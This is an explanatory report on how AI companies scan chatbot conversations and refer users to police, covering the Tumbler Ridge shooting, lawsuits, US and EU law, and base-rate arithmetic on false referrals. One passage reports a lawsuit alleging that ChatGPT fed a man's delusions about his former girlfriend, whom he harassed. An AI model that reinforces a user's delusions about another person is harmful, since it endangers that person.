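# The harms of over-referral when AI systems report users to police

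## How does a conversation with an AI system reach the police?

Companies that run AI chatbots scan what people type for signs of violence or child abuse, and give some users' details to the police. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told police or other authorities about possible violence more than 200 times between July and September 2026. Each of these was a referral, meaning that the company decided to send a user's details to the police without the police asking for them. Staff make that decision. A chatbot that contacts the police by itself raises separate problems.

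Over-referral means referring cases to the police when the expected harm of doing so exceeds the expected benefit. It comes in four kinds. A false referral names someone who is not dangerous, such as a novelist who drafts a bomber's confession with a chatbot's help. A trivial referral is accurate but concerns something too minor for the police, such as a tenant telling a chatbot that he will let down his landlord's tires. A duplicate referral repeats another, as when two companies report the same man because he pasted the same threat into both of their chatbots. An unactionable referral, whether or not it is true, lacks the information officers need to act on it, as when a chilling message is tied to a throwaway e-mail address and no location.

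Whether a report is an over-referral depends on what the company could reasonably expect at the time. If a user's messages made an attack likely enough, reporting him was right even if he turns out to have been harmless. A company can also be correct about a user and still over-refer, by wasting people's time with a report that nobody can use.

### One conversation at OpenAI

Suppose a man spends several evenings telling ChatGPT about his grudge against a former colleague, then asks how office buildings usually guard their side entrances. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026) describes what would happen next.

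OpenAI first screens content automatically, using classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Any of these can raise a flag, an automated signal that a message or account may break a rule or show danger. The question about side entrances would probably not raise a flag alone, since security guards and screenwriters ask the same thing, but the grudge might.

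A trained employee then reviews the flagged material alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. OpenAI says it includes this step because its automated systems can detect a worrying signal without capturing what the user meant. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, find a rule violation, or escalate the case. A serious violation leads to a ban, which may extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal.

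Only a limited subset of cases goes on to a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall level of risk against what OpenAI calls "structured criteria." Mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult ones. If the investigators conclude that the conversations show an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. (It has treated suicidal users differently: as the CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains, OpenAI steers them to crisis lines and does not automatically refer them.)

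Banning a user and referring them to police are separate decisions, and OpenAI does not refer most of the users it bans for violence. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had banned an account in June 2025 but had not referred it to police because they saw no credible and imminent planning. The account's owner later carried out the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account under its revised criteria.

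Those revised criteria make "imminent and credible" a looser test than it sounds. OpenAI will now refer a user who has not discussed a target, a means or a time. That is sensible up to a point, because people who plan violence don't always describe the plan to a chatbot. But a target, a weapon and a date are the most obvious evidence that a threat is imminent, and a reviewer who lacks all three has to infer imminence from other evidence, which OpenAI has not specified. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI's October 30 post also leaves "warning signs" undefined, although ChatGPT is to answer more cautiously when they appear.

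The threshold for a referral, meaning the level of apparent risk at which a company reports someone, therefore depends largely on the judgment of people whom outsiders cannot observe. The software's sensitivity determines how many conversations human reviewers read, and O'Leary promised that OpenAI would review that setting periodically. More sensitive software will tend to produce more referrals even if the reviewers' standard stays the same, because they see more borderline cases.

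How a report travels from the company to local police depends on where the user lives. Rijo recounts a Brazilian case in which OpenAI passed information to the FBI, the FBI forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and police arrested a farmer on suspicion of planning to kill his son. The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the police had to interpret half a conversation, even though OpenAI's own process depends on reviewers reading all of it. OpenAI has promised direct contacts with police in Canada, which should at least reduce the number of intermediaries.

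### What other companies publish

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes much less about how it decides when to report users to the police. Its privacy policy, in force since September 10, 2026, lets it share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that doing so is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property" (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). That wording is broader than OpenAI's because it covers property and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. Anthropic groups thirteen help pages under *Safeguards*, including one on police requests and another on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but none of their titles mentions referring threats.

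Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's process comes from police records. In September 2026, a Florida user allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Investigators wrote in the arrest report that Anthropic monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, and that these statements were severe enough to go to a human review team, which contacted law enforcement. This process is broadly similar to OpenAI's, in which software flags conversations before people review them. It is unclear whether Anthropic also has a separate investigation stage, as OpenAI does.

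*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an earlier case in which a user claimed, on a Friday afternoon in August, to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday and banned the account. A spokesperson said that the safeguards had worked as intended. The man said that he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the software was slow to find the message or the reviewers took the weekend to decide. Brinsa criticizes Anthropic's policies for setting out what the company may do but not who decides, how fast or against what threshold, though he does not think the company should have kept quiet.

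Police records suggest that the threshold for reporting a user may sometimes be low. *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (Focal News, 2026) counted at least nine police reports that Anthropic filed during the year over threats to its staff and offices. Five of them concerned threats made in Claude conversations, and Anthropic gave police identifying information even when its own security staff doubted that the threat was credible. The account comes from a small local outlet, and the cases are unusual because the company was itself the target. Any employer might report a threat against its own building just to have it on file. Still, Anthropic made these referrals even though the people best placed to judge the danger were unconvinced by it. A rule like OpenAI's "imminent and credible" would seem to exclude such referrals, but Anthropic's broader wording does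 not.

The public material from Google and Meta is even more general. ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' terms, quotes a Meta policy under which Meta may share information with law enforcement to address illegal activity, protect people or prevent death. Google's terms for YouTube Kids allow disclosure based on Google's "good-faith belief". These permissions are written for whole families of products. They establish that disclosure is possible but don't explain how an employee reading a chatbot conversation would decide whether to disclose it.

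None of the four companies appears to publish how many conversations its software flags, what share of those flags reviewers dismiss, how many referrals the police found useful, or how many named someone harmless. Those figures would show whether a company over-refers. OpenAI comes closest with its total of more than 200, but Rijo notes that it gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, no number of arrests and no figure for an earlier quarter. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, with "relevant data" that it has not specified.

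### Referrals and police requests

The police can also request a conversation, and the safeguards on that route are much stronger. OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) requires US authorities to present a subpoena, court order or similar document to obtain account information other than messages, and a warrant or equivalent to obtain the messages themselves. The officer must give their name, identify the account, and specify the records sought and the period they cover. OpenAI tells the user before it releases anything, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional.

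In an emergency, OpenAI may give police a user's data without legal process, but the officer must explain why there is no time for that process and how the data would avert the danger. Anthropic makes a similar exception for imminent physical harm or death.

OpenAI's counts for the second half of 2025 come from its report on government requests, and its counts for the first half of 2026 come from its page *Trust & transparency*.

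| Type of request to OpenAI | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content data | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content of conversations | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

The emergency row shows that police told OpenAI ten times in half a year that a life was at risk, and that OpenAI released data once. Some of the other nine requests may have been badly drafted or named people with no account, but the figure suggests that OpenAI closely scrutinizes emergency claims from outside the company. When OpenAI itself believes there is an emergency, no officer has to justify the disclosure, and no judge or other outside party checks the claim before OpenAI releases the data.

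OpenAI now seems to refer users to the police more often than the police ask to read what users wrote. It made more than 200 referrals in three months, a rate of over 400 in half a year, compared with 146 requests for content in the half-year before. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and requests are rising quickly.

### What the law allows and requires

Section 2702 of title 18 of the U.S. Code generally prohibits companies that offer electronic communication, or remote storage and processing, to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of their users' communications. The most relevant exception here lets a provider disclose them to a government body if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the disclosure cannot wait. Because the test is the provider's honest belief, a mistaken judgment does not by itself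 break the rule.

Two other exceptions could occasionally apply. A provider may pass on messages that it came across inadvertently and that seem to concern a crime, although a company that scans conversations on purpose would struggle to call its findings inadvertent. A provider may also disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property, an exception Anthropic might rely on if someone threatened its offices.

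Section 2702 may not cover chatbots. Congress wrote the original law in 1986 for e-mail and rented computer storage, and a person who types to Claude is not writing to another person. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both follow the statute's pattern of requiring legal process except in emergencies, which suggests that the companies expect it to apply or want to avoid testing the question in court. If it does not apply, they have more freedom to report users, because its prohibition on disclosure would not bind them.

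The emergency rule permits a company to report a threat but does not require it to, and the states' recent chatbot laws have not added that requirement. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) does not list reporting threats to the police among the themes those laws share, which are telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to users in crisis, and not posing as a licensed professional.

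Courts could still impose a duty. News Arena India draws a comparison with the 1976 Tarasoff case, in which the California Supreme Court held that a mental health professional with good reason to think a client seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Whether the same reasoning binds an AI company is an open question. The analogy is imperfect because a therapist knows the patient and the Tarasoff duty protects an identifiable victim. OpenAI's criteria already go beyond that duty by allowing a referral with no known target.

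Child sexual exploitation is the main exception to this voluntary system. Under section 2258A, a provider that gains actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it as soon as reasonably possible. The *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018* supplied the wording of that duty, and in 2024 Congress extended it to child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. Reports go to the CyberTipline, a clearinghouse run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes them on to the police. If a provider learns only that such a crime may be planned or imminent, reporting is optional.

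OpenAI sent 126,597 child-safety reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, while it made just over two referrals a day over violence in the third quarter. Child-safety reporting is therefore the best available guide to what happens when companies report on a large scale, although a file that matches a known illegal image is far stronger evidence than an angry message.

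Official oversight of the voluntary channel is limited. According to PolicyRisk's summary of section 2702, the Attorney General must tell Congress each year how many accounts the Department of Justice received content from through emergency disclosures, and must summarize the reasons for those disclosures where an investigation closed without charges. The summaries of closed investigations come close to a public record of mistaken referrals, but they cover only disclosures to the Department of Justice, not tips sent directly to a county sheriff or city police force.

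The European Union goes further and requires companies to report some threats. Under Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities of the member state concerned if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The crime may be past, present or likely to happen. This threshold is lower than "imminent and credible," so a company may have to report a threat that doesn't meet that standard.

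Whether Article 18 applies to chatbots depends on whether they count as hosting, which the act defines as storing information that users provide, at their request. The user's half of a saved chat history seems to fit this definition. The model's replies fit less well, and a company could argue that storage is incidental to what a chatbot does. Anthropic accepts that "certain features" of Claude.ai fall under the act, and OpenAI publishes transparency reports under it, but neither fact settles whether a private conversation counts as hosting. If Article 18 does apply, OpenAI's reviewers could have discretion over whether to report the man with the grudge in Ohio but be required to report him in France.

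## Why are AI companies under pressure to report more users?

Most of the pressure comes from the Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which a user OpenAI had banned killed eight people. Victims' families, survivors and a Canadian province have since sued the company for not reporting the user to police.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI's software flagged a teenager's conversations about gun violence several times in June 2025 (Owen and Hayes, 2026). She was from Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal first reported that employees who read the conversations were worried enough to consider calling the police. OpenAI decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold for referral to police and only banned the account. A spokesperson later said that the company tries to balance privacy against public safety and to avoid the unintended consequences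 of overly broad referrals (CGTN, 2026). *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, by two McGill University researchers, urged ministers to regulate chatbots (Owen and Hayes, 2026).

After the ban, she opened a second account and went on using ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it did not detect her. The company found the second account only after her name became public. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, and then herself. She also injured about two dozen others.

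Sixteen days later O'Leary sent the letter announcing OpenAI's looser criteria, under which it would now refer the account. The shooting apparently did not start this change, since O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago," which probably means before the attack. If so, the company loosened its threshold while it had the banned account in its records, and either did not review the account again or reviewed it and did not refer it.

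The account also seems unlikely to have met a test of imminence, since the attack was eight months away when OpenAI banned her. A reviewer in June 2025 who took "imminent" literally would have been right to decide against a referral. OpenAI still describes its threshold as an "imminent and credible" risk, but if that threshold now covers this account, "imminent" must include people who seem likely to attack at some unknown time. Such people surely far outnumber those about to attack this week.

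The case for referring her anyway is strong. OpenAI could see what she typed but not whether there were guns in the house, whether a school had complained about her or whether police already knew her. Police can check all of that in an afternoon. Several weak signals can be alarming together, and only a referral lets police combine them. A ban leaves the person as dangerous as before, and the company can no longer see what she is thinking unless it catches her next account.

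Preventing an attack is also worth many police visits that turn out to be unnecessary. If a visit in June 2025 had had even a one-in-ten chance of preventing this attack, it would have saved 0.8 lives on average, which would easily justify a few hours of police time. But this calculation starts from the one account whose owner did attack. OpenAI was choosing a rule at the time for every account that looked like hers, and the public does not know how many there were.

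### What the lawsuits allege

By early September 2026 OpenAI faced 37 lawsuits over the shooting. Families of seven people whom the shooter killed or injured sued in April, and thirty people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on September 2. All filed in federal court in California. British Columbia announced its own California suit on September 21.

OpenAI does not dispute that there was a flag, a human review and a ban, but no referral to the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is "deeply sorry" that the company did not alert them, as Turki (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*. The dispute is about what the reviewers concluded and who, if anyone, overruled them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) gives both accounts. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators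 judged the conversations to be "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says that the head of that team had no part in the decision, that the investigators report to him, and that public relations played no role.

The conversations would help to settle whether the June 2025 decision was reasonable, but OpenAI has not given them to British Columbia, according to the province's attorney general (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI may have good legal reasons for withholding them during a lawsuit. Meanwhile, people are citing the case as proof that the old threshold was too high without having read the messages that fell below it.

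The families' lawyer said in April that they would probably seek more than US$1 billion from OpenAI (battlefordsNOW, *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The claims include negligence, wrongful death, and aiding and abetting. As of May, courts were still working through the basic legal questions in these and similar cases, according to Edelson PC (2026), the firm that brought the suits. One of those questions is likely to be whether AI companies have a duty similar to the therapist's duty in Tarasoff. If the courts decide they don't, the negligence claims will become much weaker.

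In a separate case, a woman sued OpenAI in California in April 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. OpenAI had reportedly flagged his account and then restored it, which would make this the second time it failed to act on a warning from its own software. *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that OpenAI had suspended the account again by the time of an emergency hearing, where a judge ordered the company to keep it locked until May 6. The order lasted about three weeks and did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

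Governments have also pressed AI companies to report more users. Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting and came away disappointed, and the justice minister threatened legislation unless the company changed its approach quickly (BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*). In March, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP, as Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. The request makes sense as a way to find other cases like Tumbler Ridge, but it would also invite reports about people who were angry eleven months ago and have since calmed down, especially since the reviewers know what happened after OpenAI didn't report the shooter.

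Florida has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials, going back to March 2024, on users who threaten others. Employees who write down a reason for not reporting a user now have to expect that a prosecutor may read it.

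### The Florida stalking case

The best public evidence that a referral can protect someone also comes from Florida. Over about two months in early 2026, a man in Palm Beach County told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend and then himself. He described waiting for her in her gym's parking lot, said he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, and wrote that he would kill her "by the end of this month." In May, OpenAI made an emergency disclosure to the FBI, the FBI notified the county sheriff's office, and deputies arrested him. Detectives compared the chat logs with anonymous messages the woman had saved and found details that pointed to him, according to court records cited in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026).

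On August 13 he pleaded guilty to making written threats, aggravated stalking and unlawful use of a communications device. The judge withheld adjudication, which in Florida means the man has no felony conviction, and gave him eight years of probation, including two with a GPS ankle monitor. He may not own weapons or contact the woman. The judge said he accepted the deal only because she had agreed to it, according to Berrien in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*.

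The referral may have prevented a killing. The man was already stalking his ex-girlfriend, and a deputy who read the logs saw rehearsal and planning in them rather than emotional outbursts. His lawyer, however, says he never owned any guns. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that in March he threatened to kill her by the end of the month. That deadline passed before OpenAI contacted anyone, so either he was less determined than he sounded, or OpenAI was slow and she was lucky.

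The referral was right, because it helped the police stop a man who was terrorizing someone. But it does little to support a looser threshold, because he had named a target, a weapon, a place and a date, and a reviewer applying OpenAI's old criteria should have referred him too. The argument for reporting people who say less than that is based on Tumbler Ridge, and the evidence from that case is still private.

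OpenAI cites results like these when it says that its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots." Rijo notes that the company supported the claim with links to two news stories, one apparently about this Florida cyberstalking case and the other about the Brazilian farmer. Brazilian authorities held the farmer for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. An arrest looks like a prevented attack even if no attack was coming. If the farmer is innocent, as his lawyer maintains, OpenAI is advertising a false positive (a person wrongly reported as dangerous) as a success.

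### What a mistake costs the company

Suppose an OpenAI reviewer is deciding whether to refer a borderline conversation to police. If she dismisses it and the user kills someone, her decision may end up in a lawsuit, and she may blame herself. Kwon told NPR that staff know they may have to make a decision "they'll think about for the rest of their lives." If she refers the user and he turns out to be harmless, officers lose an evening and frighten him by coming to his door, but she may never hear about it.

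A simple model shows how far this could pull a company away from what is best for the public. Reporting a user benefits the public if

p × s × H > C

where *p* is the chance that the user will attack, *s* is the chance that the police stop the attack if someone warns them, *H* is the harm the attack would do, and *C* is the full cost of a referral, including police time and the harm to a user who is innocent.

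The company's own calculation is different. It loses some amount *L* in lawsuits and reputation if a user it could have reported goes on to attack, and it pays some amount *c* in staff time for each referral. It also escapes most of the blame just by having made the report, even if the police then do nothing useful with it, so *s* largely drops out. The company gains from reporting a user if

p × L > c

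Suppose, as a hypothetical, that an attack does $100 million of harm to the public and also costs the company $100 million if it hadn't reported the attacker. A referral costs society $10,000 in total, of which the company bears $1,000, and the police stop one in five of the attacks reported to them. The public then benefits from a referral only if the user has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of attacking, while the company benefits at 1 in 100,000. Reporting a user whose risk falls between those thresholds is over-referral that benefits the company. Other figures would also produce a gap whenever most of the cost of a mistaken report falls on people outside the company, and the gap widens when the police can do little with the reports they receive.

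Companies do bear some costs for reporting people, and these could narrow the gap.

Staff time, the most obvious constraint on referrals, may lead companies to make more of them. Two or three referrals a day is a trivial workload for a company of OpenAI's size, but investigating a flag properly takes much more time. A reviewer who can't decide after an hour can save a second hour by sending the case to the police, who then investigate it at public expense.

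Losing users would hurt AI companies, and some users will leave or say less if they think an employee might call the police, because people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. But a few hundred referrals among hundreds of millions of users will affect almost nobody personally, so users will react mainly to publicity. So far, publicity about not reporting users has been much worse for OpenAI than publicity about reporting them. A well-documented case of police hurting somebody because a short story was mistaken for a real threat could change that quickly.

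US privacy law does little to discourage mistaken reports, because the federal disclosure statute tolerates honest errors. Federal law penalizes companies for failing to report child abuse material but not for failing to report threats of violence, so the pressure to report threats comes from lawsuits and government ministers. European regulators have more power to deter mistaken reports, since they can fine companies up to 4% of worldwide turnover for serious breaches of data protection law. A company that reports too freely there risks a fine, though the EU's own duty to report some suspected crimes may give it a defense.

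AFP's *OpenAI facing waves of lawsuits over mass shooting* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' legal team alleging that OpenAI kept quiet about the Tumbler Ridge account "because reporting one case would mean reporting thousands." OpenAI rejects the plaintiffs' account of its motives, and nobody has tested the allegation in court, but it is economically plausible. A company that reports thousands of people has to hire staff to do it, has to explain why its product attracts so many alarming conversations, and makes it harder to argue later that it had no duty to report the next one. If those burdens were decisive in 2025, companies then had an incentive to report too few people. A billion-dollar claim and a criminal investigation have probably reversed that incentive, but not necessarily for good. If OpenAI wins the Tumbler Ridge cases, *L* shrinks and companies again have more reason to stay silent.

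Liability could also lead companies to scan fewer conversations. The suits against OpenAI depend on the flag of June 2025. If the company had never scanned the conversations, there would have been no flag, no staff debate and no decision for a lawyer to attack. A smaller company might reasonably conclude that not scanning is the safest policy. That would be worse than moderate over-referral, since it would miss the Florida stalker as well. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants the law to require companies to report violent threats, according to Bond. Such a duty would not discourage scanning if it also required companies to scan, but it would not by itself give them more reason to avoid mistaken reports.

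Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the pressure has led to more referrals, because the company has published no earlier figure to compare with its 200 or so for the third quarter of 2026. That total is small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Under the crude version of the model, one would expect many thousands of referrals, so something is holding OpenAI back, perhaps conscientious reviewers or the drawbacks described above.

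OpenAI is also adding responses that stop short of calling the police. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. This should help with users who are troubling but probably harmless. Until now, OpenAI could leave their accounts open, close them or report the users to the police. But the pauses also create a new kind of record, and if a user attacks someone after OpenAI has paused his account twice, the victims' lawyers will ask why it did not call the police the second time.

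OpenAI's two public success stories are not evidence about the 200 referrals either, because both happened before the quarter that count covers. Deputies arrested the Florida man in May, and the Brazilian farmer's 54 days in custody must have begun around June 20. The company's first Community Safety Report will cover July to December 2026, so it will not include the number of people OpenAI referred before it changed the threshold unless the company adds older figures.

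## How many of the users who are flagged are dangerous?

Almost certainly, very few flagged users are dangerous. Hardly any of a chatbot's users are planning serious violence, so even software that rarely makes mistakes will flag far more harmless people than dangerous ones. Reviewers dismiss most of the flags, which helps a lot, but harmless people could still outnumber dangerous ones among those the company refers to the police. Outsiders cannot work out the proportion for OpenAI, partly because, as Rijo notes, the company did not say how many users or conversations its roughly 200 referrals came from.

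### An illustrative calculation

The base rate is the share of all users who are planning serious harm. A system's sensitivity is the share of those people it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless users it wrongly flags. Its positive predictive value is the share of flagged users who are dangerous. The last two are easy to confuse. Nearly all of a system's flags could be wrong even if it flags only 1 harmless user in 10,000, a rate that sounds as if 99.99% of its flags must be right.

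Bayes' rule connects the four quantities:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has 1 billion weekly users and that 100 of them, or 1 in 10 million, disclose a real plan to hurt someone in a given week. If the company's software flags 90% of these people and 1 in 10,000 harmless users, it flags 90 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones. Roughly 1 in 1,100 flagged users is dangerous.

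If reviewers then read the flagged conversations and pass on 80% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, the company refers 72 dangerous people and 1,000 harmless ones. The share of dangerous people is about 75 times higher than before the review, but 14 out of every 15 people referred are still harmless.

If the company tells its reviewers to be less strict, they might pass 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones. The company would then refer 81 dangerous people and 5,000 harmless ones every week, which is nine more dangerous people and 4,000 more harmless ones than under the stricter review.

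These inputs are all invented. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest the same, to show how much that input affects the result.

| Assumption changed | Dangerous people referred | Harmless people referred | Share of referrals that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| 1,000 real plans a week | 720 | 1,000 | 42% |
| 10 real plans a week | 7 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
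| Software catches only 50% of real plans | 40 | 1,000 | 3.8% |
| Software wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 | 72 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| Software wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| Reviewers keep 90% and pass 5% | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

The share of flagged users who are dangerous depends mostly on the base rate and the false-positive rate. Sensitivity affects that share much less, though it matters to the victims of people the software misses.

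The base rate depends heavily on what counts as danger. A hundred real plans a week would have to be mostly plans for violence against partners, relatives and acquaintances, because mass shootings are far too rare. If the company counted only mass shootings as danger, and ten future attackers a year disclosed their plans to the chatbot, the same software and strict reviewers would refer about 7,000 harmless people for each attacker.

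The example produces about 14,000 referrals a quarter, roughly 70 times OpenAI's actual total, so at least one of its assumptions must be badly wrong for OpenAI. Perhaps OpenAI's users disclose far fewer real plans than the example assumes, or its reviewers are much stricter. OpenAI may also miss many users who disclose real plans. If 100 users a week really did so, it would be failing to refer more than four-fifths of them even if every referral it made was correct.

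Staffing limits give some reason to suspect that the software misses many dangerous users. Reading 100,000 flagged conversations a week at five minutes each would take about 200 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. A small team can keep up only if the software flags fewer people, which usually means it also catches fewer of the dangerous ones.

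### Where to set the threshold

Detection software often gives each case a score, and engineers choose the threshold at which it raises an alert. Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026) explains that a low threshold catches more potential threats but causes more false alarms. Reviewers face the same trade-off when they decide how worried they must be before contacting the police.

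Let *p* be the probability that a particular user is a real danger, *B* the benefit of referring someone dangerous, and *C* the harm of referring someone harmless. The expected benefit of a referral is *p* × *B*, and the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *C*. The referral is worth making if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

If a correct referral does 99 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, the company should refer anyone with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. Most of the people it refers could then be harmless even if it never over-refers.

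In the hypothetical from the discussion of OpenAI's incentives, a correct referral was worth about $20 million on average and a mistaken one cost $10,000, so referrals are again worthwhile for the company if more than about 1 in 2,000 of the people referred are dangerous. The strict reviewers' referrals easily pass this threshold, since about 1 in 15 of the people they refer is dangerous. The looser rule adds 4,009 referrals, and these also pass because 9 of the people referred, or about 1 in 445, are dangerous. On these figures, the company should adopt the looser rule.

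If a mistaken referral costs $100,000, because some police visits go badly and users who hear about them stop confiding in chatbots, the threshold rises to about 1 dangerous person in 200. The extra referrals under the looser rule then do $180 million of good and $400 million of harm. Across everyone referred under that rule, 1 person in 63 is dangerous, but this average is above the threshold only because it includes the 72 dangerous people whom the strict rule would have caught anyway.

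This is why a company should judge its threshold by the marginal case, the least worrying person it still refers. Its referrals could do much more good than harm on average and still include thousands of people it should leave alone. The figure of 1 in 445 is also an average, and some of those 4,009 people will be much less worrying than others.

The rule also implies that the threshold for a referral should depend on what the user seems to be planning. If a user might be planning to bomb a full stadium, and a correct referral would be worth $1 billion, then a 1 in 10,000 chance that the threat is real justifies a referral even when a mistaken one costs $100,000. A threat to punch a neighbor needs much stronger evidence. People who want companies to refer more users have a good argument, since it would be strange to demand proof before reporting a possible massacre.

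This argument has limits, though. The police can do less with a vague report, so *B* is often smaller in the cases with the lowest *p*. A reviewer also probably can't tell a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 100,000 risk by reading a conversation. If she can't, a threshold between the two won't help her decide, and a large enough *B* would justify referring almost anyone who frightened her. *C* may also rise as reports increase and the police have less time for each.

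Police can sometimes make *C* much smaller by checking their records before they visit anyone. This might have helped at Tumbler Ridge, where local police already knew of other worrying behavior by the attacker (Mother Jones, 2026). A fairly low threshold for referral is much easier to justify if police respond first with a quick search of their files than if they start by sending two officers to the door. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that a legal duty to report could bring police many referrals based on ambiguous signals and leave them to gather the context needed to tell which threats are real.

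### How well professionals predict violence

The reviewers in the example keep 80% of the dangerous people and dismiss 99% of the harmless ones. Research on violence prediction gives little reason to expect such accuracy. Fortune (2026) points out that violence is hard to predict even for trained mental health professionals, who see dozens of patients, whereas AI platforms have hundreds of millions of users.

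*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined results for 24,847 people in 13 countries to study nine tools that psychiatric hospitals and criminal justice systems widely use to judge whether someone will offend. Such tools typically take a group of professionals many hours to complete. Those designed to predict violence rated 92% of the people who later became violent as moderate or high risk, but they also gave that rating to 64% of the people who did not become violent.

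Across samples, a median of 41% of the people these tools rated as moderate or high risk went on to be violent. The median for everyone assessed was about 32%, so a clinician who skipped the assessment and predicted violence for every person would have been right nearly as often.

The same tools would be useless for screening the public. They would flag about 640 million of a billion chatbot users if their error rates stayed the same, and roughly 1 in 7 million of those flagged would be among the 100 with a real plan. This comparison is a little unfair, because Fazel and colleagues counted moderate-risk people as predicted to offend. When they left those people out, the tools correctly cleared 72% of the nonviolent people instead of 36%, but at that rate they would still flag more than a quarter of the harmless users. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using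 such tools alone to decide on detention, sentencing or release.

Results were similar eleven years later. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of people who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. Four tools had enough good data to combine. Depending on the tool, a randomly chosen person who became violent had scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not 64% to 72% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. In the few studies that reported it, between 30% and 74% of the people rated as dangerous later committed a violent offense. These figures may overstate or understate the tools' accuracy, because the review judged 49 of the 50 studies to be at high risk of bias.

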